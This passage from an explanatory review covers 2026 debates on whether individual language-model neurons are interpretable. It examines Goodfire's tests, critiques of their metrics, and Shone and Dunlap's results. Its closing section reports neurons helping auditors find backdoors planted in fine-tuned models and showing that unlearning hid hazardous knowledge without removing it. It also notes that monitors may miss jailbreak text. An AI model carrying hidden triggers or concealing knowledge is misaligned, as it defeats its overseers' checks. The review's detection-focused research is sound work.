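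The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this expansion to related meanings "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs.

A determined reader can connect almost any two triggers after the fact, so a plausible link between them is weak evidence. Watching a neuron acquire its triggers one after another during training is better evidence, because the intermediate steps must appear. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, acknowledges that the percentage changes with the definition of "one thing" and with how many weak activations are counted, and advises treating it only as a rough indication.

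Other researchers were less impressed than many of the essay's readers online. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their objections from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thought the essay would give outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. The International Business Times, in its report on Cammarata, adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

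Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's objection is mostly about that last question. Even if 90% of neuron poles have a short, correct description, researchers could still know very little about how thousands of them together produce an answer.

### What Goodfire's tests measure

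Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had defended neurons before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which contains the technical results that the essay had promised. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Its MLP layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

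| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of MoE neuron activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% | The model relies mainly on strong activations |
| Predict from a description whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | The description identifies the right general kind of text |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage | The description predicts the firings that matter to the model |
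| Write text from a description | Activations higher than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | The description identifies something that makes the neuron fire strongly |

In the first test, if the model's loss was 2.00 before the ablation, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, which means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 6%. The test doesn't use descriptions, so the result would be the same even if nobody could say what any of the strong activations meant. It is still useful because it suggests that a description can leave out a neuron's weakest activations without missing much of what the neuron does.

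In the study's language model, most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, but in ResNet-50 the weaker activations had most of the effect. Even in the language model, a list of ten or twenty top passages could miss most of the influential range, because the top 3% of 10 million activations is 300,000.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by examining its connections as well as the text it fires on. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later ones it affected, then grouped firings that worked in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

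Under this definition, two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model processes them similarly. This is a reasonable way to define a neuron's function, but someone who reads the top examples and finds them unrelated is using a different definition. Some of the disagreement about how many neurons have one meaning is therefore about what counts as one meaning. The researchers also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

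### Why random text is an easy contrast

AI agents experimented on the neurons and then wrote the descriptions. A separate language model, the judge, used each description to predict where the neuron fires. The judge was 95% accurate, but it was tested on random text, which contains few hard negatives.

Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado and someone describes it as "American states". If 2% of random passages mention a state, the judge will accept every passage on which the neuron fires and wrongly accept 2% of the others. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of passage, its accuracy is 99%, even though the description is far too broad. If the other passages were all about Utah and Wyoming, its accuracy would be 50%. A score of 95% therefore shows that the descriptions usually get the general subject right, but not that they distinguish a neuron from others that fire on similar subjects.

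In the third, more demanding test, the researchers ablate a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that the judge has predicted token by token from the description. More accurate activations undo more of the damage. The score is the amount undone as a percentage of the most that could be. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is restorable, a score of 73% means that the predicted activations recover about 0.006.

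This improves on the usual simulation score because wrong predictions count more when the model depends on the activation. But the test covers only strong activations, and the 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how much a constant value would recover in the same places. If a neuron's strong activations are all close to 8, writing in 8 each time would undo most of the damage while ignoring the text.

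The test also combines activation evidence with an intervention, which makes its results easy to misread. The judge predicts only how strongly the neuron fires, and the test uses the neuron's real output vector, so a description can get a perfect score without mentioning what the neuron contributes to the output. Although the score measures damage to the model, it tests only the description's claim about which inputs activate the neuron.

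If text written from a description activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, this shows that the description captures a real trigger. A description based on a coincidence in the top examples would probably fail this test. But the test doesn't show that the trigger is the only one, or that the neuron fires every time the concept appears. A text that repeats "Colorado" in every sentence might exceed the highest activation in those tokens without revealing the tornado mode. Text written to produce extreme activations may also be unlike the model's usual input.

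### Objections about models and data

The 92.2% figure covers only the experts that the router chooses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the ablation left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that Goodfire's method keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8% without it. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The corrected figure still supports the claim that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the model's performance.

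The same post also reports results from the same test on 23 open models, where the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, both well above the figure for Goodfire's model. The number of neurons needed per token still rose because larger models have so many more neurons.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
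|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with Goodfire's claim that single neurons can be described, since a neuron can have a clear meaning whether or not activations are sparse. But descriptions of single neurons are far from an explanation of the model. Accounting for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would require considering about 286,000 active neurons, even if every one had a perfect description.

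The router may also make neurons in MoE models look more selective than they are. A neuron can seem to respond to a narrow set of words because the router never sends its expert the others. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two MoE models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not hold for Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai did not check this way and in which the choice of expert depends much less on which word the token is.

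testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from. The post argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and that an explanation should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. It proposes tests on random words, jailbreaks, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

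The objection is plausible because BERT's neurons seemed to have a different meaning in each corpus. A large corpus makes an overly narrow interpretation less likely, but it can still contain very little of the unusual text that a safety monitor needs to handle. If a neuron's description holds on ordinary web pages but fails on jailbreaks, those failures would barely lower the reported accuracy. The same concern applies to the ablation result, since a small average rise in loss could hide a large rise on rare kinds of text.

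### A neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from what a neuron adds to the model's output. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, based on the text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention "John".

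This neuron has one simple function when judged by its output, although its inputs make it look like a typical case of unrelated meanings, since password cracking and the Bible have little in common. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, the reverse of its output vector w. A researcher who interpreted w would therefore be interpreting the opposite of what the neuron adds.

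The example comes from near the end of a 32-layer model, where the effects of features are usually easiest to express as words. But Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that looking at outputs can help interpret earlier neurons too.

They also report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that a neuron's contribution usually makes sense on any given occasion, but it doesn't refute the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it could contribute one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever contributing both together.

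The results were less clear-cut for facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron was necessary in those cases. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and readings of their output vectors.

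The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Beating keyword search means more than beating random text, because counting words was already a strong method on AxBench. The result suggests that the neurons respond to more than a list of harmful words. Training a classifier is still the better choice when labelled examples are available, but neurons are a reasonable detector when there are none.

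The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. SAE features had done much worse on AxBench, but Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what each adds to the output, which may explain part of the difference. Their result supports the output claim for those neurons, but doesn't show that a typical neuron would steer well.

Shone and Dunlap then compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. Researchers had planted hidden behaviours in some of these models, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This tests practical value well because the right answer is known, and an interpretation that merely sounds plausible won't lead to it.

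They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this, since a model can give the same wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.
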